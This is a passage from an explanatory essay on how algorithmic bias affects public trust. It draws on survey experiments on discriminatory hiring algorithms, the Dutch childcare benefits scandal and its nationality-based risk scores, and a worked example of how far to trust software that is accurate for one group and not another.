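Seeing biased results affected participants' opinion of the system more than their desire to use it, which did not fall, according to Penn State. This may be partly because about 80% of participants were White, so most belonged to the group for which the system worked perfectly.

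Trust also seems to depend on whom the bias harms. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, asked 604 people in the United States to think of a friend of a different race who was otherwise similar to them. Participants then imagined that they and their friend used the same automated service, such as a bank's website, and that one of them got a worse result. People of colour trusted the system less when they got the worse result than when their friend did. White participants showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because they were less likely to see their own bad result as part of a wider problem.

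In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), all 716 participants read about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified White ones. Their trust in it was low, averaging −1.40 on a scale from −3 to 3. Because every participant knew about the discrimination, this figure doesn't show how much the discrimination reduced trust.

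Some participants first read about the history of racial discrimination in American hiring. This made White participants more negative about the algorithm and participants from other racial groups more positive. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human prejudice can make an algorithm look more objective, even if it discriminates. Someone who expects unfair treatment from recruiters might reasonably prefer an algorithm they think is less unfair.

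All these experiments measured what people said in a questionnaire, not whether they stopped using a real service. Many people can't stop, because a job applicant doesn't choose the employer's software and a family that wants state benefits can't apply for them elsewhere.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities, which administered childcare benefits, began using an algorithm to look for fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how this "risk classification model" scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it received higher risk scores. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them.

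The Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. A missing signature or a late payment towards childcare costs could lead to an accusation and a demand to repay large sums at once. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some families fell into debt or lost their homes, and some couples divorced. The scandal became public in 2018 and led the cabinet to resign in 2021.

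NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely on average to be selected for checks, according to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. The country's data protection regulator had already objected to how the authorities handled nationality. The authorities should have deleted their records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). GDPR Enforcement Tracker reports a fine of €2.75 million.

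Amnesty International argues that using nationality reveals a belief that people of some nationalities are more likely to commit fraud. If so, prejudice shaped the choice of a feature, which is different from prejudice bias in the data, because a record of someone's citizenship can still be accurate. Like Rotterdam's fraud label, the scores also didn't separate honest mistakes from cheating, which weakened them as a guide to fraud.

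The algorithm was only partly to blame, because it helped decide whom officials investigated but not how they treated those people. Amnesty International calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal and also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings. The authorities had to show that their fraud detection seized enough money to cover its costs, which gave them a reason to pursue parents whether or not the accusations were true.

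If the authorities had chosen parents by lottery, fewer of those selected would have had foreign backgrounds. If parents with foreign backgrounds really were twice as likely to be selected as other parents, equal rates would have spared half of the ones who were selected. But a missing signature would have been just as disastrous for anyone still selected. The model did make mistakes harder to correct, because the civil servants handling a case couldn't see why it had a high score.

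These families might stop trusting their government for several reasons, so the effect of bias is hard to separate out. A false accusation, a ruinous debt and an official's refusal to explain would each be reason enough. The families also felt the effects long before anyone could show them how the model used nationality, because the authorities kept its workings hidden. The cabinet's fall shows that politicians faced consequences, but it doesn't measure public trust. To isolate the effect of bias, researchers would need to compare wrongly accused parents who knew about the nationality factor with similar parents who didn't.

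### Whether people forgive a faulty instrument

People might forgive an oximeter that misreads dark skin more readily than software that has learned recruiters' stereotypes, because the oximeter's error is not based on prejudice. None of these experiments tests that directly. Two come close, but their results support different conclusions.

In Bigman and colleagues' sixth study, 783 people read about the same sort of hiring discrimination, but with different information about who was behind it, and rated their outrage from 1 to 7.

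| Who discriminated | Average outrage |
|---|---|
| A human resources specialist | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company known for mistreating women | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with nothing said about its programmers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company known for treating women equally | 4.96 |

When an algorithm's programmers were sexist, its discrimination angered people as much as discrimination by a person did. This fits the idea that people forgive innocent faults more easily, although Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the anger may have been about how the company treated its own staff.

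Lima and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions. They told others the same thing and added that it would repeat any biases in those decisions. Neither explanation changed how fair participants thought the algorithm was or how much they trusted it.

The two results are compatible if a suspected motive affects anger more than trust. Anger depends partly on blame, but a patient who blames no one for a faulty oximeter might still refuse to rely on it, because trust is about what the device will do next. However, Lima and colleagues compared an algorithm that had copied human bias with one whose bias had no stated cause, and many participants may have assumed a human cause for the second as well.

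A better experiment would describe the same system and the same errors to every participant and change only the stated cause. Some participants would read that the errors came from a sensor that worked badly on dark skin, and others that they came from data labelled by people who held a stereotype. The experiment should measure anger and trust separately, then offer participants a repaired version. People might return to a system with a new sensor sooner than to one with new labels, because they can more easily believe the fault is fixed.

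Whether people can see an error may affect their trust more than what caused it. When half the labels in Chen and Sundar's sample were wrong, people rated the training data about three points less credible on a seven-point scale. A happy face labeled "sad" is an obvious mistake. In the later experiments, nearly all the sad faces were Black, but every label could still be correct, and most people saw nothing wrong.

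### Warranted distrust and too much trust

People are right to trust a system less if it makes more mistakes about them, and a campaign to restore their confidence without correcting the mistakes would harm them. But distrust can also go too far. For example, a patient with dark skin has good reason to doubt a reassuring oximeter reading, but not to ignore an alarming one.

People often rely on AI advice too much or too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that users with the highest trust relied on it too much, while those with low trust relied on it too little. The experiments weren't about bias, and bias adds a further difficulty because the right amount of trust may differ between groups.

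Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 75% of patients in each of two equally large groups, A and B. A program correctly diagnoses 90% of group A and 60% of group B.

| What the doctor does | Correct in group A | Correct in group B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always follows it | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Follows it only for group A | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

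Always following the software harms group B, but a hospital that checked only the overall figure would miss this, because the figure is the same whether the doctor always follows the software or ignores it. Trusting it only for group A gives the best results, but then group B gets no benefit from the software, so the hospital still has reason to correct the data.

Too much trust may be the greater danger when bias is hard to see, because nothing prompts people to be careful. Signs of good practice can add to that trust. In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that evidence of racial diversity among the people in the training data, or among those who labelled it, was associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust in the system. A diverse set of faces is a reasonable sign that a dataset doesn't suffer from under-representation,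 but it doesn't show whether the labels are right. Job applicants might trust hiring software more if they saw that half the people in its training data were women, even if prejudiced managers had rated every one of those women too low.
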